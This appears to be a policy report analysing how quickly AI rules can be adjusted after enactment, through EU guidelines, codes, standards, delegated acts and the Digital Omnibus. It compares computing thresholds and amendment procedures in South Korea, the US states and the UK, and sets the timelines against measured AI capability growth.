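Article 6(5) of the Act gave the Commission until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines on which AI systems are high-risk, with a comprehensive list of practical examples. Three days before the deadline, Interoperable Europe's *Guidelines for implementing the AI Act* (2026), a notice on an EU website, said only that guidance would come during 2026. The Commission published a draft on 19 May. It later extended the consultation from 23 June to 23 July, according to the compliance company Secure Privacy. The final text was due by the end of the year but does not appear to have come out by early December, ten months after the Act's deadline.

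*European Commission Misses Legal Deadline for AI Act Classification Guidelines*, a report on the technology news site Hyperight, blames the delay mainly on the Digital Omnibus, which the Commission proposed in November 2025, less than three months before the deadline. Waiting made some sense, since guidelines on rules that were about to change might soon have been wrong. But the Commission published the draft guidelines before the Omnibus became law, so it could probably have published a draft earlier.

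The newsletter datalawgy, in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, suggests that the postponement of the high-risk rules may make up for the delay in the guidelines. Companies may indeed get more time between the two. The original timetable gave them six months between the guidelines and the first high-risk rules. Those rules now start on 2 December 2027, so companies will have eleven months if the final guidelines come out at the end of December 2026. However, the Omnibus entered into force only on 27 July 2026, six days before the original start date. For most of the first half of the year, companies had to prepare without the guidance the Act required, for rules that might apply in August.

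There is little evidence of how companies used that time, but their advisers published many recommendations. The DPO Centre, a data-protection consultancy, urged companies to list where they used AI and record why they considered each system high-risk or not. The law firm Gowling WLG said that using the draft as a roadmap was the only sensible approach for most businesses. Companies that took this advice were planning around a draft that the Commission had not adopted and could still change.

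### Why one was quick and the other slow

The European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models had to define only a few terms, and could draw most of the lines by amount of computation. No single number can determine whether software that schedules job interviews is high-risk. The Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) had to cover both AI in regulated products and a long list of sensitive uses, with examples for each.

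The number of enforcing authorities also differed. The Commission alone enforces Chapter V, so in 2025 it was mostly explaining its own plans. National market surveillance authorities enforce most of the high-risk rules, so the Commission needs an interpretation that they will accept. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) state that the member states have already given input through the AI Board and that the Commission will consult the Board again before adopting the guidelines.

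But involving several authorities does not always delay guidelines. National authorities also play a large part in enforcing the transparency duties, yet the Commission approved the guidelines on those duties in July 2026, less than three months after it published the draft on 8 May. The start date was probably more important. The Commission had refused to postpone Chapter V, and most of the transparency duties also kept their date of 2 August, so late guidelines would have been embarrassing. For the high-risk rules, the Commission itself had proposed a later date, and once politicians were arguing about when the rules should begin, there was much less pressure to meet the deadline for explaining them.

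Some subjects had no draft guidelines at all. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, found that the AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents by early 2026, so providers had to rely on the Act, draft standards and their own judgement. The Commission decides which questions to answer first, except for the few guidelines with a legal deadline.

### How guidelines bind the Commission

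The Commission wrote in the 2025 guidelines that they do not bind providers and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But it also wrote that it would base its enforcement on the guidelines, which limits what it can do. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), a case about guidelines on cartel fines, the Court held that the Commission may not depart from its published guidelines in an individual case without giving reasons compatible with equal treatment.

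If the same principle applies to the AI guidelines, the Commission could not fine a company as a provider after a 30% modification while leaving similar companies alone, unless it explained what made this modification significant. It has left itself room to make that argument by calling the fraction indicative and saying that every case needs its own assessment. More precise wording would have given companies more certainty but made it harder for the Commission to act on a small modification that made a model much more dangerous.

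This protection is weaker for high-risk systems, because the national authorities that enforce the rules did not write the guidelines. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects these authorities to follow the Commission's reading, and Secure Privacy advises any company that departs from it to document its reasons. A national authority could still read Article 6 more strictly than the Commission does, and a company would then have to rely mainly on the Act itself.

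Guidelines also don't protect companies from later changes to them. The Commission reserved the right to amend or withdraw the 2025 guidelines. The companies in *Dansk Rørindustri* complained that the Commission had applied a new method of calculating fines to a cartel that predated it. The Court rejected the complaint because companies have to expect that enforcement policy may change. A company that modifies a model has a better argument, because it may have stayed below the one-third threshold specifically to avoid becoming a provider, whereas a cartel is illegal under any guidelines.

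Guidelines have no waiting period, so the Commission can revise them quickly, but companies may get little warning. A delegated act normally gives them at least three months, the length of the objection period. With guidelines, the Commission could change the fraction while a company is halfway through a training run. It could reduce this risk by applying a new fraction only to modifications that begin after publication. The new fraction would then take longer to reach every model on the market, but the Commission could still publish it within weeks, and companies would know which fraction applied before they paid for the training.

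## Adjustable AI rules in South Korea, the United States and the United Kingdom

In the EU, the Commission holds most of the power to adjust AI rules after legislators have passed them. South Korea gives this power to its cabinet and president. Three US states keep most of it in their legislatures, and the United Kingdom divides it between a regulator, a minister and Parliament. South Korea and the three states all use a threshold of 10^26 training operations, ten times the EU's, to decide which developers or systems have special safety duties.

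### South Korea's enforcement decree

South Korea's AI Basic Act and its enforcement decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters. An enforcement decree is a binding rule that the government makes to fill in the details of a statute. Ko, Mok and Kim, writing for IAPP, noted that the Act leaves many technical details of its obligations to such decrees.

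One of those details is who has safety duties under Article 32. A company must assess and reduce the risks of an AI system throughout its life cycle if training used more than a certain amount of computation, but the National Assembly left the number to the decree. The government chose 10^26 operations, the law firm Cooley (2026) reports, and cited the U.S. standard as one of its reasons. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* gives the number as operations per second, a measure of computer speed, but the decree counts the total operations used in training. A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips running at 40% of its peak speed would take about 29 days to perform 10^26 operations.

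The government can also extend the rules for high-impact AI to new uses. The Act covers listed areas, such as student assessment, and any other area "prescribed by Presidential Decree" that significantly affects life, physical safety or basic rights (*Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, CSET translation). In the EU, adding a high-risk use requires a delegated act, which the European Parliament can veto.

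To amend the decree, the Ministry of Science and ICT writes a draft, consults other ministries and publishes it for comment, normally for at least 40 days. A committee reviews any new regulatory burden, and the Ministry of Government Legislation checks the legal drafting. The cabinet then approves the text, and the president signs it. The National Assembly can tell the government that a decree departs from the statute, but it cannot veto the decree.

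The ministry first reported a draft of the original decree on 8 September 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion*. The formal comment period ran from 12 November to 22 December (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2025). The decree took effect 71 days after the formal draft came out, less than half the time a delegated act would probably need. An amendment that changed only the number could presumably take effect at least as quickly.

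The comments seem to have had little effect. Civil-society groups called the draft "virtually non-existent" as regulation, while companies said it would make them less competitive. The government then announced it would finalise the decree largely as drafted, according to MLex's *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*. The comment period ended a month before the Act took effect, so the government had little time for a substantial rewrite.

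The ministry can adjust part of the scope even faster by notice, which a minister can issue without the cabinet or the president. The law firm Baker Botts describes a draft notice that adds risk criteria for frontier systems to the computing threshold. Stricter criteria could therefore exempt a system from the safety duties even if the decree's threshold stayed at 10^26. The government does not appear to have changed that threshold since January 2026.

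### The American order that set the number

The figure of 10^26 comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order directed the Commerce Department to require companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. Both thresholds applied until the Secretary of Commerce set technical conditions, which the Secretary was then to update regularly.

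The department never revised the threshold. In September 2024 it proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly and kept the threshold for models at 10^26. It had not completed the rule when President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. Trump could do this by signing an order of his own, because one president's executive order does not bind the next.

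The proposed rule had to go through notice-and-comment rule-making, the normal procedure for binding rules from US federal agencies. The agency publishes a proposal, takes written comments, responds to the significant ones and publishes a final rule with its reasons. The rule normally takes effect at least 30 days later. The White House reviews important rules before the agency publishes the proposal and before it publishes the final version. These steps could fit into less than a year, but the preparation often takes much longer. In 2009, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, studied 16 rules and found that they took about four years on average from the start of work to publication, ranging from one year to nearly 14.

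Agencies normally have to repeal a rule by the same procedure they use to make one. If the Commerce Department had finished its rule in 2024, revoking the order would probably not have ended the reporting duty. The new administration would have had to propose a repeal, take comments and defend its reasons in court. Congress can overturn a recent rule more quickly, with a simple majority in both houses and the president's signature, so it could still have overturned a rule completed in the last months of Biden's term.

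A government that wants a rule to remain after it leaves office has reason to accept a slower procedure, which makes the rule harder for a later government that opposes it to change. The choice is more difficult when the rule contains a number that will soon be out of date, because the slower procedure also makes the number harder to correct.

### California leaves the number to its legislature

Eight months after Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, California put the order's computing threshold into a statute. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, defines a "frontier model" as a broadly capable model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" is a company that has trained or started to train such a model and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic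 risk.

The law requires the California Department of Technology to recommend every year whether to update these definitions, with the first report due by 1 January 2027. The department can only recommend changes, and any change needs a new statute, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* points out.

The department has to consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will cover it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. It must also align its definition with any federal one, as far as that fits the purpose of the law. A computing threshold is simpler than a capability test and easier to apply before training, but outsiders have trouble verifying it, as the inflated public estimates of the computing used to train Claude models showed.

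Most of Anthropic's 2026 models were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, even counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as SB 53 does. They therefore fall outside the law's definition of a frontier model, and Anthropic does not have to publish a transparency report when it releases one of them, though it may still count as a frontier developer because of a larger model. The department's task is to recommend a definition that covers models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", and the 10^26 threshold no longer reliably covers them.

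The department accepted public input only until the end of May 2026, six months before Anthropic disclosed this. It can still use newer evidence, since the law requires it to assess recent developments. The state's tracker, California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, does not yet list a report as filed. If the legislature passed an ordinary bill in 2027 in response to a January 2027 report, the bill would normally take effect on 1 January 2028, 19 months after public input closed. An urgency bill could take effect at once, but needs a two-thirds vote in both houses.

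California had considered a faster way to update its rules. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required a state agency to issue regulations every year updating the definition of a covered model, according to LegiPlex. The California expert report that shaped SB 53 called for thresholds to be "flexible and readily updated", as quoted by the law firm BCLP. SB 53 provides for a yearly review but leaves any changes to the legislature. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* expresses doubt that the department can persuade legislators to keep updating the threshold.

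A good argument for California's choice is that moving a computing threshold is partly a political decision, so elected politicians should answer for it. They can move quickly when they want to. On 9 July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener announced the amendments that added the transparency duties to SB 53, in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, and the bill became law 82 days later. But legislators are less likely to find time every year for a technical correction that few voters will notice.

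California may soon need a stronger instrument anyway. After a series of incidents with AI agents, Newsom ordered state agencies in September 2026 to develop new safety plans, which revived parts of the bill he had vetoed (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). Recommendations announced in November call for the state to set baseline standards for all AI companies and have the authority to order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). They would presumably need legislation to bind companies. The standards would also need frequent updating, so legislators would have to decide again whether to let an agency do it.

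Singer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that early choices, such as which companies the law covers, will shape for years how California manages AI risks. If so, the department's first report matters more than its advisory status suggests, because legislators may find it easier to keep the definitions once companies have organised themselves around them.

### New York and Illinois

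New York's supervisory office can make rules but apparently cannot change the threshold of 10^26 operations, which is set in section 1420 of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Section 1429 authorises the office, part of the Department of Financial Services, to adopt rules "to implement the provisions of this article as needed". A rule that replaced 10^26 with another number would contradict the statute rather than implement it.

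The office has more freedom over what companies report. Under section 1429, it "may consider" additional reporting or publication requirements, for example on what companies disclose after a critical safety incident. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), calls the rule-making authority broad. That seems right for reporting, although a company could argue that the office may only consider such requirements, not impose them. That argument is fairly weak because the sentence appears under the heading "rulemaking authority".

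New York agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule and allow at least 60 days for comments. The New York State Department of Financial Services took almost a year from proposal to adoption for the last major update of its cybersecurity rules for financial companies. It published the *Proposed Second Amendment to 23 NYCRR 500* (2022) on 9 November 2022, revised it, and adopted the *Second Amendment to 23 NYCRR 500* (2023) on 1 November 2023. The AI office has opened registration for large developers, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), but does not appear to have adopted any rules. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

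Illinois gives its emergency management agency less power. SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, contains the same threshold but has no general rule-making clause. The agency decides the form of companies' disclosure statements and must recommend changes to the Act every year, starting by 1 January 2029. New York's office has a similar duty to recommend changes from 2028.

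Both states also let future federal rules replace some of their own. The Illinois agency must list on its website any federal law, regulation or guidance that is at least as strict, and a developer can then comply with the Act by following it. The New York office must issue a regulation to designate a federal text, which can replace only the state's rules on incident reports. If a federal agency later changed a designated guidance document, companies' duties in both states could change without a vote in either legislature. The state agencies would have to withdraw the designation if the federal text became too weak.

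State legislatures have sometimes passed statutes faster than agencies make rules. New York's bill to replace the entire RAISE Act was introduced on 8 January 2026 and became law on 27 March, 78 days later, according to LegiPlex. The Illinois Senate passed SB 315 on 21 May and the governor signed it on 6 July, 46 days later, according to Digital Policy Alert. Conditions were favourable in both states, because one party controlled both houses and the governorship in each. New York's governor had also agreed the changes with the legislature when signing the original Act in December. A contested change under divided government could take years or fail.

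The most adjustable rules in New York and Illinois are the ones companies write for themselves. A large developer must publish a safety framework, comply with it and review it at least once a year. If the developer makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A developer that violates its framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for a later one.

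Neither statute requires anyone outside the company to approve changes to its framework, so a company can respond to a new danger in days without waiting for an agency, but it can weaken a commitment just as quickly. In AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The argument works if customers, journalists or legislators notice a weaker framework and respond in ways that hurt the company. A developer worried about a faster competitor may weaken its framework anyway and accept the criticism.

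### Statutory codes in the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom has no general AI statute, but its data protection law provides for statutory codes of practice. The Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator, writes these codes, and they apply to any organisation that handles personal data in the way they cover. Companies do not sign these codes, unlike the EU's voluntary ones.

In 2025, Parliament gave the government the power to make regulations requiring the Commissioner to write codes on new subjects. The planned code on AI and automated decisions is one of these. It could explain, for example, what an employer must do to give a rejected applicant meaningful human review of an automated decision, but it could not regulate even a very dangerous AI system if the system uses no personal data.

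The Commissioner must consult before writing a code and then submit the final text to the responsible minister, who lays it before Parliament. Either House can reject the code within 40 days, not counting longer parliamentary breaks. If neither does, the Commissioner issues it, and it comes into force 21 days later. A code therefore takes at least about 61 days to come into force after it is laid before Parliament. Amendments follow the same process, including consultation, so even a small correction takes at least as long.

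A code can be delayed before it reaches Parliament. The Commissioner submitted the code on children's use of online services in November 2019, but the minister did not lay it before Parliament until 11 June 2020. It came into force 83 days later, on 2 September, so the wait for the minister was more than twice as long as the parliamentary stage. Organisations then had another year to adapt.

Failing to follow a code does not by itself make an organisation liable. But under section 127 of the Data Protection Act 2018, a court must take a relevant provision of the code into account if it was in force at the time. Suppose the AI code said that a human reviewer must have the authority to overturn an automated rejection, and an employer used a reviewer who could only confirm it. A rejected applicant who sued would still have to prove a breach of data protection law. The judge would have to consider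 the code when deciding whether a breach had occurred, and the employer would need a good explanation of how its review was meaningful.

The Commissioner can publish ordinary guidance on AI without going to Parliament, and can change it much faster, but courts do not have to take it into account. The two-month procedure gives the text more weight in court and gives elected politicians a chance to stop it. The delay seems reasonable for a code about fair decisions on job applications, which should change slowly, but less suitable for a computing threshold.

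| Rule | Who may change it | Who may block the change | Minimum time | Used by early December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea: computing threshold in the decree | Cabinet and president, on the ministry's draft | Nobody outside the government, short of a new statute or a court ruling | Normally 40 days for comments, plus approval; the first decree took 71 days | To set the threshold, but apparently not to change it |
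| US federal: threshold in the 2023 order | President; Commerce Department for the technical conditions | Congress by statute; courts | One day for the president | Never revised; revoked in January 2025 |
| California: threshold in SB 53 | Legislature, after yearly recommendations | Either house; governor's veto, unless two-thirds of both houses override it | No fixed minimum; an ordinary bill normally takes effect the following January | No; first recommendations due by 1 January 2027 |
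| New York: threshold in the RAISE Act | Legislature | Either house; governor's veto, unless two-thirds of both houses override it | No fixed minimum; the 2026 rewrite took 78 days to become law | The rewrite kept 10^26 |
| New York: reporting rules | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Legislature by statute; courts | Normally 60 days for comments | Apparently not |
| Illinois: threshold in SB 315 | Legislature | Either house; governor's veto, unless three-fifths of both houses override it | No fixed minimum; SB 315 took 46 days from its first Senate passage to signature | No |
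| UK: statutory code on AI and automated decisions | Information Commissioner | Either House of Parliament; the minister can delay laying it | About 61 days after laying | Not yet for AI; used for children's online services |

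## How long each route has taken

The EU amended the AI Act by statute in 250 days, 33 fewer than outside experts took to write the voluntary code for general-purpose AI. This counts against the main argument for secondary instruments, that they can change faster than a statute. The table shows the main EU routes up to 5 December 2026.

| Route | Start | End | Days | Deadline | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
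| AI Act | Proposal, 21 April 2021 | In force, 1 August 2024 | 1,198 | None | A new statute |
| General-purpose AI code | Kick-off, 30 September 2024 | Published, 10 July 2025 | 283 | Missed by ten weeks | Detailed commitments for Chapter V |
| Code on AI-generated content | Kick-off, 5 November 2025 | Published, June 2026 | 208 to 237 | Ready before the duties began | Commitments on marking and labelling |
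| Guidelines on general-purpose models | Draft, 22 April 2025 | Approved, 18 July 2025 | 87 | Missed the Commission's own target of May or June | Who counts as a provider |
| Guidelines on high-risk systems | Draft, 19 May 2026 | Apparently unfinished | 200 so far | Missed (2 February 2026) | Nothing final |
| Harmonised standards | Request, May 2023 | First standard, October 2026 | About 1,250 | Missed twice | One standard, on quality management |
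| Delegated act on the computing threshold | Power available, 1 August 2024 | Not adopted | 856 so far | None | Nothing |
| Digital Omnibus on AI | Proposal, 19 November 2025 | In force, 27 July 2026 | 250 | Met with six days to spare | High-risk rules postponed, some duties trimmed, two bans added |

Two of the eight routes are unfinished, and leaving them out would make secondary instruments look faster than they are. The guidelines on general-purpose models took 87 days from the first draft, but those on high-risk systems have already taken more than twice as long.

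The same kind of instrument can also take very different amounts of time. The Parliament and the Council used the same legislative procedure for the AI Act and the Omnibus, but took almost five times as long over the AI Act. The standards bodies took more than four times as long to publish their first standard as the experts took to write the code, although both were writing technical detail that companies may choose to follow.

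### The late standards

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, for standards on high-risk systems in May 2023. They had until April 2025 and missed that deadline. In June 2025 the Commission updated its request and gave them until August, which they also missed. The first standard, on AI providers' quality management systems, came out in October 2026, about 18 months after the original deadline. The others were still under development that month, according to the European Parliament's briefing.

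That makes about 41 months from the request to the first standard, slightly longer than the AI Act took. The standards bodies had a harder start than the code's drafters, because the Commission made its request more than a year before the Act entered into force. They probably had to redo some early work when the legal text changed. The second deadline was hardly realistic either, since they had not finished after two years and the extension ran only to August.

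The Commission had still not requested any standards for general-purpose models. If it requested them in January 2027 and the first standard took another 41 months, companies would have to rely on the code until June 2030.

The Omnibus gives the standards bodies more work by requiring the Commission to request, "without undue delay", standards that let a company comply with the AI Act and the EU's product-safety laws together. The Commission had proposed linking the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards or other support tools, but the final law sets fixed dates. If important standards are still missing in December 2027, companies will have to comply without them unless the Parliament and the Council pass another law to postpone the rules again.

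### How the Omnibus passed

The Commission collected views for months before it proposed the Omnibus. In spring 2025 it opened three consultations that included questions on simplifying digital rules, and received 718 responses. That autumn, a call for evidence received another 513. The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment, the study of costs and alternatives that normally accompanies a major EU proposal, arguing that the amendments were technical and that it had no policy options it could meaningfully compare.

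The Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement by 7 May 2026, 169 days after the proposal. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the Council gave its final approval on 29 June. The regulation is dated 8 July and entered into force on 27 July. The formal steps after the provisional agreement took 81 days, nearly as long as the whole public process for the guidelines on general-purpose models.

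Those 81 days were uncomfortable for companies preparing for 2 August. In *Provisional agreement reached on AI Omnibus package to amend EU AI Act* (2026), published on the day of the announcement, the law firm Simmons & Simmons told clients that it expected no material changes before adoption, but listed questions it could not answer without the full text. One was whether the later date for watermarking AI-generated content applied to all systems or only to those already on the market. A company launching a new image generator that summer needed to know. The extra time turned out to apply only to existing systems.

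### Was the statute really faster than the code?

Whether the Omnibus beat the code depends on when the clock starts.

| Starting point | General-purpose AI code | Digital Omnibus on AI |
|---|---|---|
| First public call for participants or views | 345 days, from 30 July 2024 | 474 days, from 9 April 2025 |
| Official start | 283 days, from the kick-off meeting | 250 days, from the proposal |
| First public draft | 238 days, from 14 November 2024 | 250 days, from the proposal |

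The code was faster on two of the three measures. The first comparison is a little unfair to the Omnibus, because the consultation that opened on 9 April 2025 was mainly about a strategy for encouraging the use of AI. The third is probably the fairest, because it measures the time from a text that people could criticise to a finished one. On that measure the two took about equally long, which is a poor result for the code, since its main advantage is supposed to be speed.

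Part of the explanation is that the Omnibus was easier to draft, since it mainly postponed and trimmed duties. The code's drafters had to work out from a few general articles what a company should do about a dangerous model.

But the Omnibus also contains new law. The Parliament and the Council added the ban on fake nude images and another on AI-generated child sexual abuse material, neither of which the Commission had announced. The conditions are fairly detailed. According to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the final text, a company may not sell a general image generator if such output is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result and the company has not taken reasonable measures to prevent it. The legislators agreed on the bans within 169 days of the proposal, and the bans applied 209 days after that. However, the bill already had to pass quickly, and few politicians would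 have wanted to defend apps that produce this material. A ban that large companies opposed could have taken much longer.

Deadlines probably explain how long each route took better than the content does. The code, the guidelines on general-purpose models, the transparency guidelines and the Omnibus were all ready only six to 23 days before the relevant duties were due to begin. Each process seems to have taken most of the time available. If so, the figures of 250 and 283 days partly reflect how long before August the work started.

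Deadlines for delivering a text worked much less well than start dates for the rules. The code, the high-risk guidelines and the standards all missed their deadlines, with no immediate consequence for whoever was late. A start date puts more pressure on drafters, but politicians can postpone it, as they did for the high-risk rules.

The Omnibus also had strong political backing. The Commission reported broad support for simpler rules, and member states had discussed the subject in Council working parties before the proposal came out. But we cannot tell from one case how much this backing contributed to its speed, because the bill also faced a pressing deadline. It might have taken two years without the deadline, or failed despite it if the bill had been unpopular.

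The Omnibus shows that the EU can amend the AI Act in about eight months, but not how often it would manage that. Eight routes are too few to rank the instruments by speed, and they also affected one another. The late standards were a reason for the Omnibus, which then helped to delay the high-risk guidelines. A fairer comparison would need a second version of the code and a statute that tightens a contested duty without a deadline forcing a vote, neither of which exists yet.

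### The time before anyone starts

For some rules, the procedure accounts for only a small part of the delay. By 5 December 2026, the Commission had gone 856 days without using its power to amend the computing threshold. The procedure itself should take about 154 days from a finished draft. If the Commission had presented a draft that day, the total would be 1,010 days, and the procedure would make up 15% of it. Cutting the objection period to the two months used in the machinery rules would save only about 3% of the total.

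The Omnibus also involved a wait, as the Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025, roughly seven months after the standards bodies missed their first deadline in April. The legislative procedure took another eight months, so almost half of the response time had passed before the Parliament and the Council had a proposal to vote on.

Waiting time depends on priorities and staff, and the choice of instrument does little to change either. In the Omnibus proposal, the Commission listed twelve further sets of guidance it was preparing, on subjects from incident reporting to the overlap with data protection law. Officials have to weigh any new problem against that list, however short the procedure is. The Commission also estimated there that the AI Office would need the equivalent of 53 full-time staff for its new tasks, only 15 of whom could come from elsewhere in the Commission.

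Legislators can speed up a slow procedure by shortening an objection period or letting officials use a simpler instrument. If officials don't start the procedure at all, it helps more to set a deadline for a decision and a consequence for missing it. For example, a threshold could expire unless the Commission renewed it. That would force a decision, but a missed deadline would leave companies without a threshold, so it would be safer to have a default value take effect instead.

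### How far AI moves in the meantime

Whether 283 days is slow depends on how quickly AI changes. If a measure of capability doubles every *d* days, then over a procedure lasting *T* days it grows by

growth factor = 2^(T/d).

The evaluation organisation METR publishes a widely used measure called the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that an AI agent is predicted to complete with a given probability, usually 50%. In January, METR (2026) estimated that the time horizon of leading models had doubled every 131 days since 2023. Over the 283 days it took to write the code, that gives

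2^(283/131) = 2^2.16 ≈ 4.5.

If the best model could handle two-hour tasks when drafting began, the best model at publication could handle nine-hour tasks. Over the two years that may pass between reviews of the code, the length of tasks the best model can handle would grow by a factor of about 48.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well models choose experiments in AI research. A model designs experiments on one of eight research problems, and a separate coding agent, the same for every participant, runs them. The score is the computation the best human expert needed to reach a given result, divided by the computation the model needed. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, so it needed less than half as much computation as the best expert. Scores have doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025. At that rate, they would grow by a factor of 8.6 in 283 days and 256 in two years.

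| Measure and doubling time | 87 days (guidelines) | 283 days (code) | Two years (review) |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR time horizon, 131 days (trend since 2023) | 1.6 | 4.5 | 48 |
| METR time horizon, 89 days (trend since 2024) | 2.0 | 9.1 | About 290 |
| TasteVal, efficiency of experiments, 3.0 months | 1.9 | 8.6 | 256 |
| TasteVal, final result, 14.6 months | 1.1 | 1.6 | 3.1 |

The TasteVal factor of 8.6 would apply to a code started now. Before December 2025, the efficiency score doubled every 14 months, so it grew by a factor of about 1.6 while the experts were writing the actual code. The two-year factors also assume that today's trend will last. Even if it does, the 95% confidence interval for the TasteVal doubling time runs from 1.7 to 5.0 months, so the two-year factor could be anywhere from 28 to almost 18,000.

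At METR's doubling time of 131 days, the 856 days in which the Commission left the computing threshold unchanged correspond to growth by a factor of about 93. The procedure for a delegated act would then multiply that by only 2.3.

### What the measures capture

METR's time horizon covers mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, which is rarely true of work in ordinary jobs. METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had, and it had timed humans on only five of the 31 longest tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

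The doubling time seems more robust than the individual time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty about how long humans take to complete tasks. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, while counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If the doubling time were 10% longer or shorter, time horizons would grow by a factor of between 3.9 and 5.3 over 283 days, a range narrow enough to make little difference to a regulator.

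A factor of 4.5 is harder to interpret, because the same growth factor can stand for a small or a large improvement. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from three-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Progress on checkable tasks may also be a poor guide to progress on work that needs judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam compared task lengths estimated from METR's trend with figures from inside two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as the tasks that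 AI could handle at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. A constant gap would not affect the growth factor, but Naam argues that the gap is widening, which would make a factor based on real work lower.

TasteVal tests something narrower than METR does. It gives models a research problem instead of asking them to find one, and each experiment runs on a single chip with a quick and clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of the tasks, efficiency fell by roughly half for both models they tested, one older and one newer, so there is no sign that progress is slower on the messier version. But none of the 540 submissions they classified contained a genuinely new component, and progress could slow if further gains require one.

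The last two rows of the table come from the same test. Models now reach a good result with far less computation, but the quality of their final result has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. A regulator who worries that AI will speed up AI research should probably look at efficiency, because it works like a multiplier on a company's computing power, while a regulator concerned with what the finished work can do has more reason to look at the final result. Neither number measures danger, which also depends on safeguards and on who has access to the model.

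The four factors in the table range only from 1.1 to 2.0 over 87 days, so drafters can still picture the models their text will apply to. Over two years they range from 3 to about 290, which makes numerical limits and lists of required tests risky in a text that may go unrevised for that long.

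## Legal limits and control by parliaments, courts and the Ombudsman

The EU treaties reserve some parts of the AI Act for the Parliament and the Council, so these parts can change only through new legislation, even if they become outdated. If the Commission changes them through a binding measure, the Court of Justice can annul that measure. Guidelines and codes of practice are not binding, so they are much harder to challenge in court. People who object to them have mostly written open letters or complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions but cannot order them to act.

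### What only the legislature may decide

Under Article 290 TFEU, a law that lets the Commission adopt delegated acts must define the objectives, content, scope and duration of that power, and the essential elements must stay in the law itself. The treaty does not define "essential", so the courts had to define it. The leading case is the 2012 judgment in *Parliament v Council* (C-355/10).

In April 2010 the Council adopted a decision on sea operations coordinated by Frontex, the EU's border agency. It allowed border guards to stop and search ships and to take the people on board to a country outside the EU. The Council relied on a power in the EU's border code to adopt additional surveillance measures. The Parliament had fallen short of the majority it needed to veto the draft, so it challenged the decision in court.

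The Court annulled the decision because the rules required political choices between conflicting interests, and because they could interfere with people's fundamental rights so seriously that the legislature had to be involved. The Court also held that judges have the last word on what is essential and must decide it from objective factors. A matter could therefore be essential even if it were described in the AI Act as a technical detail.

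Part of the decision was headed "guidelines", and the Council argued that this part was not binding. The Court looked at how the text worked rather than its title, and treated the guidelines as binding because they became part of the plan for each operation.

The Parliament won, but the judgment came more than two years after the decision, and the Court left the rules in force until new ones replaced them in 2014.

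### Would a new computing threshold pass?

A delegated act that raised the computing threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 operations would probably survive a legal challenge. Article 51(3) expressly gives the Commission this power, and the legislators themselves chose the test of high-impact capabilities, the duties that follow and the company's right to rebut the presumption.

A strict reading of the 2012 judgment suggests otherwise, since moving the threshold also means weighing safety against the burden on companies. But nearly every delegated act involves some weighing, so it is more useful to ask whether the legislature has already done enough of it to guide the Commission. The legislature has mostly done so for the threshold, although it left partly open whether the stricter tier should cover whichever models are most advanced or all models above a fixed level of danger.

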